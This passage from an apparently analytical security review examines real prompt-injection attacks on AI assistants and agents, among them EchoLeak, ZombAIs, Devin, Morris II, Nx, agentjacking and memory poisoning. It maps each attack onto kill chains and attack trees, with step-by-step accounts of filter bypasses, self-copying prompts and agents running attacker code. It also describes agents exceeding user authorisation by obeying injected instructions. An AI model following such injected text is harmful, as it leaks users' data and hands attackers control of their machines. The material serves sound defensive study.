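To get the data out, the researchers had the model write a link to their own server and add the most sensitive information in its context window to the address. Opening the link would send that information to the attacker. Copilot's filter removed external links from answers but recognised only the most common way of writing them in Markdown, the language Copilot uses to format its answers. Markdown also allows the address to go on a separate line, and the filter missed links written that way.

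This version still required a click, so the researchers replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material, and this blocked the attacker's server. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image from Teams, which passed the request, including the secret, to the attacker's server.

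| Step | Stage | Class | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email passes the classifier | Initial access | Conversational | Internet to mailbox |
| Copilot retrieves it beside internal files | Initial access, after a wait in the mailbox | Conversational | Mailbox to context window |
| The model writes a secret into an image address | Action on objective | Conversational | Context window to Copilot's answer |
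| The link filter misses the address | Action on objective | Conventional | Copilot's answer to the user's browser |
| The browser requests the image | Action on objective | Conventional | Browser to Teams |
| Teams forwards the request | Action on objective | Conventional | Microsoft to the attacker's server |

The email also told its recipient not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not show where the instructions had come from. An employee would have seen at most a broken image.

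EchoLeak is a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee does have to use Copilot, and the threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the victim asks it for something at least occasionally, as any regular user would.

The attacker also had fallbacks. If Microsoft had blocked only the images, the link would still have worked on anyone who clicked it. If Microsoft had removed only Teams from the list of permitted sites, the attacker could have used a SharePoint service instead, though the victim would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Either change would have made the attack less reliable without stopping it. This is a problem for the kill-chain idea that one successful defence is enough.

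Brodt and colleagues assign EchoLeak four stages: initial access, privilege escalation, retrieval-dependent persistence and action on the objective. Privilege escalation is doubtful, because for that stage they cite Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved content, not a jailbreak. Copilot was designed to mix content this way, and EchoLeak's discoverers don't describe the model refusing anything. Without that stage, EchoLeak is a fairly short chain, though it still got past several defences.

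Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for untrusted text that makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The idea is close to the confused deputy, but Ravia argues that it deserves a separate name because narrow categories lead to specific defences. Identifying the "stack overflow" within the broad category of "buffer overflow", for example, helped programmers build a protection against it. The new term is useful in one respect, because it directs attention to where each piece of text came from. Checking origin doesn't require recognising malicious wording, which the classifier failed to do.

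Some descriptions exaggerate how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete data leak from a production system, but Brodt and colleagues list two earlier demonstrations from August 2024, one against Slack's assistant and another against Copilot itself that extracted login codes. Ravia more carefully claims that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or severely limited what an attacker could take.

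Microsoft started work on the flaw in the spring of 2025 and deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and the previously overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some answers, which makes it somewhat less useful. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

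SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* records a similar, later injection flaw that could have let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot over a network. Microsoft has also fixed that flaw on its servers.

### ZombAIs and Devin: from a prompt to ordinary malware

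An agent that can use a command line can let an attacker run programs on a victim's computer, which the EchoLeak attacker never did. In October 2024 Anthropic released Claude Computer Use, which let its model Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots and running commands. Within days Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, tried to make Claude install malware. His post *ZombAIs* presents the result as an educational demonstration.

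Rehberger used Sliver, an open-source program for controlling machines remotely. TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable* explains that security testers use Sliver legitimately, but criminals often misuse it. Rehberger set up a Sliver server, prepared a program that would connect to it and put instructions on a web page. Claude visited the page, then downloaded and ran the program, which let Rehberger control the computer from the server.

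The attack crosses one boundary when text from the page enters Claude's context window, which gives the attacker initial access through a conversational attack. It crosses a second when Claude's output becomes a command on the computer. From then on the attack is conventional, and Sliver sends its commands directly to the computer.

Brodt and colleagues leave the command-and-control column blank for ZombAIs because the attacker's later orders don't pass through prompts. They fill it in for a confusingly similar demonstration from the same month, ChatGPT ZombAI, in which instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it keep checking pages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, for new orders. An investigator would find signs of ZombAIs in the computer's running programs and network traffic, but signs of ChatGPT ZombAI in a stored memory and the pages that ChatGPT fetched.

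Anthropic had labelled the product a beta and advised users to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions because of prompt injection. Rehberger acknowledged that Anthropic had been open about the risk, and described the problem as a fundamental flaw in the design of such agents rather than a bug in one product. If so, a patch to Claude could make the attack harder, but the user would still have to isolate the computer.

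Ten months later Rehberger demonstrated the same chain on Devin, Cognition's coding agent, which runs on its own machine, called DevBox. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* shows that instructions on a website or in a GitHub issue could make Devin download and launch malware. GitHub issues report bugs or request changes. Reading them is part of a coding agent's job, and on many public projects anybody can write one, so an attacker doesn't have to lure Devin to an unusual website.

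The malware gave Rehberger full control of the DevBox. This machine is separate from the developer's own computer, which limits the immediate damage. But developers often give an agent passwords or keys for other services, and an intruder who finds these on the DevBox can log in to those services. This would be conventional lateral movement and would need no further prompts.

Rehberger also found a route that required no malware. He read Devin's system prompt, the developers' standing instructions to the model, and discovered a tool that opens part of the DevBox to the public internet so that users can try software Devin has built. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* explains how an injected instruction could make Devin use the tool to publish private files without human approval. The attacker would still need to learn the public address, so a complete attack requires a way to send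 information out.

Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* recommends restricting Devin's internet access by default and preventing its chat window from displaying images and links to untrusted sites. The second recommendation addresses the browser behaviour that EchoLeak exploited in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The two products had little in common, but both displayed a model's output in a browser that would contact outside servers.

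Rehberger published these findings because Cognition had not announced a fix more than 120 days after he notified it. Willison wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that an "alarming number" of the vendors in Rehberger's reports that August had failed to fix the problem within the 90 or 120 days allowed. The demonstrations had no victims, but publication gave attackers as well as users a description of the weakness.

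### Morris II: a prompt that copies itself

Morris II, from March 2024, is a worm that Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built in a laboratory. It involves no conventional attack. They named it after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Nassi also co-wrote the promptware kill chain, so the worm unsurprisingly fits the chain well.

The target was an email assistant that stores incoming messages and retrieves relevant ones when it drafts a reply. The attack proceeds as follows:

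1. The attacker emails a prompt to the first victim. The assistant stores the message, and later retrieves it while answering somebody else. This is initial access, with the mailbox providing persistence.
2. The prompt uses role-play to overcome the model's refusals. This is privilege escalation.
3. The model includes personal data from other stored emails in its reply, or writes spam. This is the action on the objective.
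4. The model also copies the prompt into the reply. The recipient's assistant stores the message, and the process starts again there. This is lateral movement.

Brodt and colleagues call this the first demonstration of a five-stage attack. Every step is carried out through messages in ordinary language, which the email software delivers correctly. Nobody steals a password or exploits a bug in the code.

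The crucial boundary lies between the first assistant's output and the second assistant's input. The first user's organisation might assume outgoing replies are safe because it produced them, while the second user's organisation might trust them because they come from a known contact. Neither organisation would then catch text that a stranger had written several messages earlier. Analysts who draw a separate data flow diagram for each organisation could easily miss this risk, because no single diagram contains the whole loop.

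A worm that spreads by prompt injection copies itself less reliably than a conventional worm, which can reproduce its file exactly. The language model has to write out the prompt token by token, and a shortened or altered copy may fail on the next assistant. The worm also needs recipients who use similar assistants, and it spreads fastest if those assistants send replies without human review, because a person reading each draft might notice the strange text and delete it.

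The researchers had built the assistant themselves, so no vendor had a product to repair, and the worm never reached a real inbox. Later demonstrations brought self-copying prompts closer to everyday products. Brodt and colleagues list AgentHopper (December 2025), which spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories, and ZombieAgent (January 2026), which entered ChatGPT through an email or file, stayed in its memory and copied itself.

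### Nx: malware that gave orders to AI assistants

In the Nx compromise, by contrast, conventional malware prompted a language model. Nx is a free set of tools for building and testing JavaScript software. Developers download it millions of times a week from npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages.

According to the Nx team, the break-in started with a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub processes. The process inserted the title of each proposed code change into a shell command, so an outsider could put a command in the title and the process would run it. This was a conventional shell injection and involved no language model. The attackers used the injection to steal the token that authorised new releases, and on 26 August 2025 they published malicious versions of Nx and several related packages.

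Installing one of these versions ran a hidden script. On Mac and Linux computers, the script collected GitHub and npm tokens, other login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The attackers and anyone else who knew what to search for could read the stolen secrets.

The script also checked whether the developer had a command-line AI assistant such as Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission requests turned off and prompted it to search the disk for files that might contain wallets or keys and list their locations. The script added the list to the stolen data.

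The attack crossed four boundaries: from an outsider's proposal to the project's automation, from there to npm, from npm to the developer's computer, and from the malicious script to the assistant. The first three belong to a conventional attack on the software supply chain, and the prompt injection begins at the fourth. The injection was direct because the script took the place of the user. The last boundary offered almost no protection, since any program running under the developer's account could start the assistant and choose its settings.

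In kill-chain terms, the assistant carried out reconnaissance, but only after conventional malware had gained access. The script already had the developer's permissions and took the most valuable tokens by itself, so a refusal by the assistant would not have prevented those thefts. The assistant mainly saved the attackers from writing a more elaborate search program. It may also have made the script look less suspicious, because a plain-English description of the wanted files doesn't resemble the code that a malware scanner expects.

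The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the leaked data. The attackers, or others who had found the secrets, later used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. This second wave again used only conventional techniques, and it affected organisations whose staff had installed Nx on a single computer.

npm removed the malicious versions within hours. The Nx team revoked the stolen credentials and changed its release process so that a stolen token would no longer be enough to publish a package. These measures repaired the supply chain, where the attack had started. They didn't affect the final boundary, and malware from another source could still prompt an assistant in the same way.

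Nx is not among the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues list. Its absence is consistent with their definition of promptware, but a defender who studied only promptware would miss an attack with many real victims.

### Agentjacking: a false error report

Agentjacking, which Tenet Security disclosed in June 2026, also puts an attacker's code on a developer's computer, but the attacker doesn't have to break into anything first. The attack goes through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. When a web page fails, the visitor's browser sends Sentry a report using a key called a DSN, which has to be in the page's public code. Sentry tells customers that publishing the key is safe because it allows people to send reports but not to read them.

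That was reasonable while only people read the reports. Many developers now connect Sentry to a coding agent through an MCP server and ask the agent to fix whatever errors it finds. The Hacker News (2026) describes how the attack exploits this:

1. The attacker copies the key from a company's website. This is reconnaissance from outside, and it uses only public information.
2. The attacker sends Sentry a false error report. This is a conventional abuse of an open interface, which STRIDE would class as spoofing.
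3. A developer asks the agent to fix unresolved errors, and the agent retrieves the report. The attacker has formatted part of it to look like Sentry's own advice on solving the problem. This is initial access by a conversational attack.
4. The agent follows the advice and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. From here the attack is conventional.

The text crosses three boundaries: from an anonymous visitor to Sentry, from Sentry to the agent's context window, and from the agent to the command line. The second crossing causes the problem because a team might treat Sentry as a trusted source, even though some of the data it correctly delivers comes from anonymous visitors. The attack needs no jailbreak, since coding agents normally run commands to fix errors.

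Tenet tested the attack on real organisations. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with more than 100 confirmed targets. The agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* instead reports that Tenet got its test code to run through coding assistants at over 100 companies, one of them a technology firm in the Fortune 100. Neither article makes clear whether the 85% refers to companies, agents or individual reports.

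Even so, this is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because the code ran in environments that Tenet hadn't designed, on agents that other people had configured.

Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose keys could be used to submit a false report. An organisation is vulnerable to the full attack only if one of its developers has connected an agent to Sentry, asks it to deal with errors and allows it to run commands. Some of the 2,388 may not use coding agents at all. But Tenet may have missed others, and other services that accept text from the public may have the same weakness.

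According to The Hacker News, Tenet says the attack gets past firewalls and other security products because "there is nothing malicious to detect" and every action is authorised. Tenet sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The claim is fair until the agent runs the code, because each system does what its owner has permitted, but it is less convincing after that. Code that steals credentials has to read them and send them somewhere, and ordinary monitoring can sometimes detect both actions, even if a trusted program started the process.

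Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It did add a filter that blocks a specific string from the attack, which will stop exact copies but not reworded ones.

Sentry's refusal is understandable, because it couldn't collect errors from ordinary visitors' browsers if it stopped accepting reports from strangers. It could label the visitor's text more clearly before passing it on, but labels don't reliably stop a model from following instructions in the text. That leaves much of the responsibility with the agents' makers and the developers who decide what an agent may run without asking.

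Long exploit chains are also possible in public applications. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that Rein Security found one in a major retailer's assistant in July 2026, and that it could have let attackers bypass security controls. Public assistants give attackers an advantage because anyone can open one and keep trying, whereas an EchoLeak attacker has to wait for an employee to ask the right question.

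### Where each attack changes class

The point at which an attack changes class often determines who can notice it. The conversational part leaves evidence in prompts, retrieved documents and model outputs, which an organisation can inspect only if the application records them. The conventional part leaves evidence in network traffic, login records and running programs, which security teams already know how to monitor. In ZombAIs, Devin and agentjacking, those teams have their best chance of detecting the attack after the model has followed the injected instructions. In Nx, that chance came earlier, when the malicious package arrived. A team that monitored only for conventional attacks would have no comparable chance against Morris II.

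| Case | Conversational part | Conventional part | Where the class changes | Demonstration or real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Initial access, persistence in the mailbox, choice of data to steal | Sending the data out | Copilot's filter misses the address that the model wrote | Demonstration, with no known victims |
| ZombAIs, October 2024 | Initial access through a web page | Running malware, command and control | Claude runs the downloaded program | Demonstration |
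| Devin, August 2025 | Initial access through a website or GitHub issue | Running malware, command and control, possible lateral movement | Devin runs the downloaded program | Demonstration |
| Morris II, March 2024 | Initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement, data theft or spam | None | It doesn't | Laboratory demonstration |
| Nx, August 2025 | Reconnaissance of the developer's disk | Initial access, theft of secrets, later misuse of stolen tokens | The malware prompts an AI assistant, then uploads its list of files | Real attack with many victims |
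| Agentjacking, June 2026 | Initial access through an error report | Earlier reconnaissance and a false report, later code execution | The agent reads the report, then runs the attacker's code | Demonstration on real organisations' systems |

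## How many stages real attacks complete

Brodt and colleagues compared 36 incidents and studies with their promptware kill chain, including EchoLeak, Morris II, ZombAIs and two attacks on Devin. The earliest is Greshake and colleagues' attack on Bing Chat from February 2023, and the latest four date from January 2026. Brodt and colleagues concluded that attacks went from two or three stages to routinely four or more over those three years.

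### The 36 cases

The dataset has one row per case and one column per stage, with a short label where the attack included the stage and a blank where it didn't. Two of the rows are explained at length. In one, an attacker sends a calendar invitation to a Google Assistant user. The invitation's title contains instructions, which enter the context window when the user asks about upcoming events (initial access). The instructions persuade the model that it has a new role (privilege escalation). The invitation stays in the calendar, where later questions can retrieve it again (persistence). When the user next types a reply such as "thanks", the assistant uses its permissions on the phone to open Zoom (lateral movement), which streams video of the victim (action on objective). This attack completes five stages, the highest total in the dataset.

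| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) |

The paper's totals differ slightly. The case-by-case table shows 22 attacks with four or more stages, while the abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction at least fifteen, which is the number for the last period alone. According to the text, six of the 2024 attacks achieved persistence, but the table marks only five.

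Persistence and lateral movement account for most of the growth. Persistence appears in five of the 12 attacks from 2024 and 12 of the 21 later ones. Lateral movement appears in three of the 2024 attacks and eight of the later ones. Reconnaissance appears only once, in an August 2024 study where the injected prompt made the application's model examine its own context before choosing what to do. Most researchers can skip this stage because they attack a product they already know.

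### Command and control through prompts

Only two of the 36 attacks kept receiving new orders through prompts alone. The earlier one is ChatGPT ZombAI, which Johann Rehberger demonstrated in October 2024. ChatGPT read a web page whose text planted an instruction in its memory. That instruction made ChatGPT open the next in a numbered series of GitHub issues at the start of each new conversation and follow the orders in it. Rehberger could change what ChatGPT did by writing another issue, without contacting the victim again.

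Varonis Threat Labs, a security research team, disclosed the other attack, Reprompt, in January 2026. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft Copilot with a prompt in its URL. The prompt makes Copilot fetch an instruction from the attacker's server, carry it out and then fetch another, so that data keeps leaking. Brodt and colleagues counted persistence as one of Reprompt's five stages, even though the attack ends with the session. Under their own definition, it would have four stages.

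In ZombAIs and one of the Devin attacks, Rehberger used the injected prompt to start ordinary malware and sent all later commands through it. An attacker who can run programs has little reason to go back to prompts, since a model may not follow every command that a backdoor would execute. Counting the attacks that use prompts for command and control is therefore a poor way to measure how often attackers could control a compromised system.

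### Counting without privilege escalation

Brodt and colleagues recorded privilege escalation in 33 of the 36 cases, all except the three two-stage attacks. If these attacks did not actually escalate privileges, their stage counts are each one too high.

For EchoLeak and two other attacks, the label for this stage describes the product's normal behaviour rather than a refusal that the attacker had to overcome. The label for an earlier attack on Copilot describes a tool that ran automatically, and the label for GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, describes retrieval that needed no click. The table below shows how many attacks have four or more stages after removing these three labels, and after removing privilege escalation altogether.

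| Period | As coded | Without the three automatic features | Without any privilege escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 2024 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| All | 22 of 36 (61%) | 19 of 36 (53%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |

Removing the stage entirely is probably too strict, because some of the attacks did have to overcome a refusal, as Morris II did with role-play. But the last column shows how much the headline figure depends on this one disputed stage. Without it, no attack has more than four stages, and the share with four hardly changes after 2024.

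Another way to avoid the dispute is to count only the four stages that can come between a jailbreak and the final action: reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement. Twenty-two attacks include at least one of these stages, nine of those include two, and none includes three. In this dataset, "four or more stages" therefore means that an attack did at least one thing besides getting in, overriding the model's instructions and causing harm. The other 14 attacks included none of the four stages, so clearing the assistant's memory or stopping it from messaging other agents would not have prevented them.

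The count of 17 attacks with persistence also calls for some caution, because nine of them have the retrieval-dependent kind. An attacker who emails an assistant gets this kind without extra effort, since mailboxes keep messages. Only six attacks achieved the stronger, retrieval-independent kind.

### What kind of sample this is

Brodt and colleagues call their cases "prominent" and "popular" and give no other rule for including them. They also don't report having anyone outside the team check the coding. They coded some similar cases differently. A malicious GitHub issue counts as persistent in an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser but not in one that made GitHub Copilot insert a backdoor into a project. Two attacks on Claude Computer Use both began with a web page and ended with the attacker's code running, yet only the later one counts as lateral movement. The paper doesn't explain these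 differences, though there may be good reasons for them.

A few changes of this kind could reverse the trend after 2024. If two more of that year's 12 attacks had reached four stages, the 2024 share would have been 75%, higher than the 71% for the following period. The difference from 2023 is larger but is based on three cases.

The cases also come from a small group of people. Rehberger accounts for 12 of the 36. Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the kill-chain paper, also co-wrote the research behind three of the nine five-stage attacks. Nassi has worked on such attacks for years, so this overlap isn't improper, but someone who thinks in terms of stages would probably design attacks with several of them. Eight of the 21 recent cases date from August 2025, when Rehberger published a series of findings.

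Publication also favours novelty. In early 2023 a researcher could attract attention by making a chatbot leak a conversation. Two years later that result was familiar, and a new attack had to spread or persist to stand out. Applications had also gained new features and wider permissions. An attacker can't plant instructions in a memory that a product doesn't have, so some of the growth in persistence and lateral movement must come from these changes rather than greater skill. A hospital adding such features to its assistant should still take the growth seriously, because the features make longer attacks possible whoever carries them out.

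Very few of the 36 cases involved a loss. In November 2024, somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, on the 482nd attempt. Brodt and colleagues count three stages in this attack and call it the first real financial impact of promptware, but Freysa was a public game that invited people to try. In a note in their reference list, they also connect a cryptocurrency theft with hidden text that misled ChatGPT's search tool, a two-stage case whose outcome they coded only as manipulated output. The dataset is good evidence that researchers can make persistent and self-spreading attacks work, sometimes on widely used products, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how often criminals do the same.

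### Attempts on the open web

Attempts are easier to find than completed attacks, because the injected text is often on public web pages. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 indirect injections, about one per 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. Many had little to do with theft. Some site owners wanted AI tools to malfunction, and others wanted them to describe a company more favourably. A separate investigation verified ten live cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing API keys.

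*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Someone who plants such text needs only initial access and an agent that can pay. Finding the text does not show whether any agent sent a payment.

Check Point Research also found that its products' detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of what they observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed broadly stable. The researchers take this as a sign that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat, because an instruction hidden in a document usually arrives with the rest of the document, which makes the prompt long.

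The inference is reasonable but indirect. It uses length as a proxy for how the text arrived, and a user can paste a long jailbreak into a chat. Agents were also processing more web pages and documents during those months, so detectors had more long text to examine and perhaps more chances to raise false alarms. Check Point doesn't say how many prompts the percentages are based on, and it sells the detection products. Most importantly, a detected injection is only an attempt, and it may well have failed even without the detector.

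The same company found that the attacks it reviewed in late 2025 most often aimed to extract an application's system prompt, which describes the application's tools and limits. This is reconnaissance, a stage that Brodt and colleagues found only once. However, their table would not show reconnaissance if an attacker studied an application in one session and attacked it in another.

### Tools for sale

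In late July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection on underground forums. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Proofpoint calls the methods "still experimental" but no longer hypothetical. It also mentions an earlier case in which Unit 42 researchers found a scam page in real use, with hidden text meant to make an automated advertising review approve it.

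*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals as developing such tools, which is a more cautious claim than its headline. An advertisement shows that a seller expects to find buyers, but the product may not work. Check Point describes how an earlier market for criminal chatbots declined once customers found them technically weak.

In August, Cybersecurity Dive discussed these tools in the same article as MessiahGPT, a service whose sellers say it can write exploits and malware. MessiahGPT is an AI tool for attacking any target, so its sales are not evidence about attacks on LLM-integrated applications.

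A state-aligned group has used prompt injection to support a conventional attack. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the group put injection text inside an otherwise ordinary malicious script. The text targeted any language model a defender might use to analyse the script, and its subject, nuclear weapons, was presumably chosen to make the model refuse. The malware did not need a model to work. In STRIDE terms, this is denial of service against a security tool, which would help the attack go unnoticed for longer.

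### Demonstrations on live products

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents over about ten days in July 2026, with methods ranging from a forged click to poisoned memory. Manifold Security found the forged-click vulnerability in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The assistant waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could therefore fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This would happen silently if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

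The fake click is a conventional attack that requires a malicious extension in the victim's browser. The attacker doesn't have to write any instructions, because the developers had already written the nine tasks. A count of prompt injections would probably not include this attack, although the result is much the same as in EchoLeak.

Check Point's researchers demonstrated a memory-poisoning attack on OpenClaw, an AI agent. A user with no special rights sent it a series of ordinary messages on the chat service Discord, gradually filling its long-term memory with notes it trusted. Eventually the agent put that user's requests above its own rules and ran a fake system update it had previously refused, which gave the user control of the machine. Persistence came first and made the privilege escalation possible, whereas the promptware chain puts privilege escalation before persistence.

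The llms.txt test reached systems that other people had set up. An llms.txt file is a website's guide for AI agents, often with instructions for installing the site's software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that security researchers at Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software packages that were missing, misspelt, moved or otherwise out of date. Some of the abandoned names were free for anyone to claim. The researchers published test packages that would contact them when run, and the first contact came four minutes later. Agents at Fortune 500 companies were among those that ran the code. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that unclaimed references appeared on 120 domains.

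Like agentjacking, this is stronger evidence than an attack on a researcher's own machine. However, it fits the promptware chain poorly, because the attacker never puts instructions in the context window. The website's owner wrote the instructions in good faith, and the attacker only takes over the package they point to. A classifier that looks for malicious text would not flag them. Checking who published the package before the agent installs it would be much more likely to stop the attack.

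### Attacks with real targets

Pandex found one case in which somebody had already used the same llms.txt trick with real malware, so the problem is no longer limited to demonstrations. But publishing a malicious package for agents to install is still only an attempt until somebody identifies a victim.

Companies have been poisoning assistants' memories for commercial reasons. Check Point Research cites 50 cases that Microsoft found, from 31 companies that hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" links. A single click could save an instruction in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. These cases show legitimate businesses achieving persistence outside the laboratory without a jailbreak. The user may get worse recommendations for months without losing any data or money that an incident report would record.

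The 2026 attacks with the clearest victims relied mainly on conventional methods. Check Point describes a worm that spread between developers' machines and planted itself in Claude Code and other AI coding tools. Another worm, GlassWorm, hid in developer extensions and copied itself into MCP server packages across more than 150 repositories. In both cases, as in the 2025 Nx compromise, ordinary malware reached the AI tools from outside. A worm that survives in an assistant's settings is persistent in the everyday sense, but it counts as promptware only if it works by exploiting the model.

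Criminals also attack the servers and accounts around a model without trying to influence the model itself. In the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign, attackers took over poorly secured computing clusters to mine cryptocurrency. In the Bissa Scanner campaign, attackers stole credentials from more than 30,000 exposed configuration files, most commonly logins for AI services. Buyers of these logins want free access to a model and want their activity attributed to someone else. An attacker could also use a stolen login as the first step towards injecting a prompt into the owner's LLM-integrated application.

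Brodt and colleagues mention a loss that may have followed this pattern, though it isn't among their 36 cases. In March 2025, a cryptocurrency agent called AIXBT sent about $100,000 to an attacker. One of the two news reports they cite describes a scam on the agent, while the other's headline attributes the loss to unauthorised access to its dashboard. If the second account is right, someone who studied only the agent's prompts would miss the flaw.

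## Attack trees that join separate threats into paths

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and works back through the ways to achieve it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a thief whose goal, at the root of the tree, is to open a safe. The thief could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it is easy to open later. Each of these is a smaller goal that may have its own branches. To learn the combination, for instance, the thief could find it written down or get it from the owner. The branches end in leaves, which are steps simple enough to assess without dividing them further.

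Alternatives such as cutting and lock-picking form an OR, because the thief needs only one of them. Steps that must all succeed form an AND. For example, a thief who hopes to overhear the combination has to eavesdrop on a conversation and get the owner to mention the combination in it. Once the tree is complete, the analyst can assign a cost or other value to each leaf and compare the routes.

*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces attack trees to a researcher named Weiss in 1991, though Schneier often gets the credit. Weiss borrowed the idea from reliability engineers, who were already using similar trees to work out how a machine could fail. By 2013 there were more than 30 related methods.

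### Adding order and defences

A plain AND doesn't specify the order of its steps. Many analysts therefore added an ordered version, which Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015) first defined formally in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, calling it SAND, for sequential AND. In their example, an attacker can get administrator rights on a file server by gaining an ordinary user's rights and then exploiting a flaw on the server itself, which is a SAND. The attacker can also get them by exploiting two flaws in the login software in either order, which is an AND.

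An attack–defence tree also includes the defender's countermeasures. *ADTool* (2013) compares it to a two-player game in which each player can respond to the other's moves. *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) explains that countermeasures can have their own branches and that the attacker can counter them. If the hospital protected its doctors' accounts with a code sent to their phones, the tree could show an attacker stealing a phone or tricking a doctor into reading out the code.

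### Kill chains and attack graphs

A kill chain divides one attack into stages, whereas an attack tree shows different routes to the same goal. The promptware kill chain uses a single initial-access stage for all the ways the attacker's text can arrive. An attack tree can put each of these routes on its own branch and show what else that route requires.

The tree also helps show when blocking one step is not enough. EchoLeak's fallback routes for sending data out of Copilot would appear as OR branches, so to stop the attack a defender would have to block either every route or a step that all of them share.

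Attack graphs also show many routes, but an analyst usually generates them from facts about a particular system. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing graph generator to applications with several LLM-based agents. The analyst specifies which agents take user input, how the agents are connected, which model each one runs, what weaknesses that model has and which guardrails are missing. The software combines these facts using rules, one of which classes an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes user input, runs a model with a known weakness and has no input filter.

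Gandhi and colleagues tried this on a trip planner with three agents. In the resulting graph, an attacker adds a malicious website to the user's request, the research agent visits the site, and the last agent puts a dangerous location in the itinerary.

A hospital still designing its assistant may not have chosen a model yet, let alone know that model's weaknesses. Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore prefer attack trees, in which an analyst can write "the attacker steals a user's login" without knowing how the login system will work. They concede that most of their nodes are threats rather than specific attacks, so their "attack paths" could equally be called threat paths.

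The generator can combine facts in ways that an analyst might overlook, but it depends on rules that somebody wrote. Gandhi and colleagues wrote their rules for the attacks they later demonstrated, so their trip planner example shows that the software can represent a known attack, which is easier than discovering a new one.

### From a threat list to three goals

Nagaraja and Bahsi describe their method in two papers posted in March 2026. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, which they had presented at a conference workshop in 2025, explains how to build the trees and works through one of them. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* covers all three trees and adds ordered steps and defences.

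Both papers start from the threats that the authors' STRIDE analysis found in each component of the hospital assistant. They arrange these threats under three goals an attacker might have: intervening in medical procedures, leaking patient records and disrupting access to the system. For each threat, they examine which goal it could serve and what would have to happen first.

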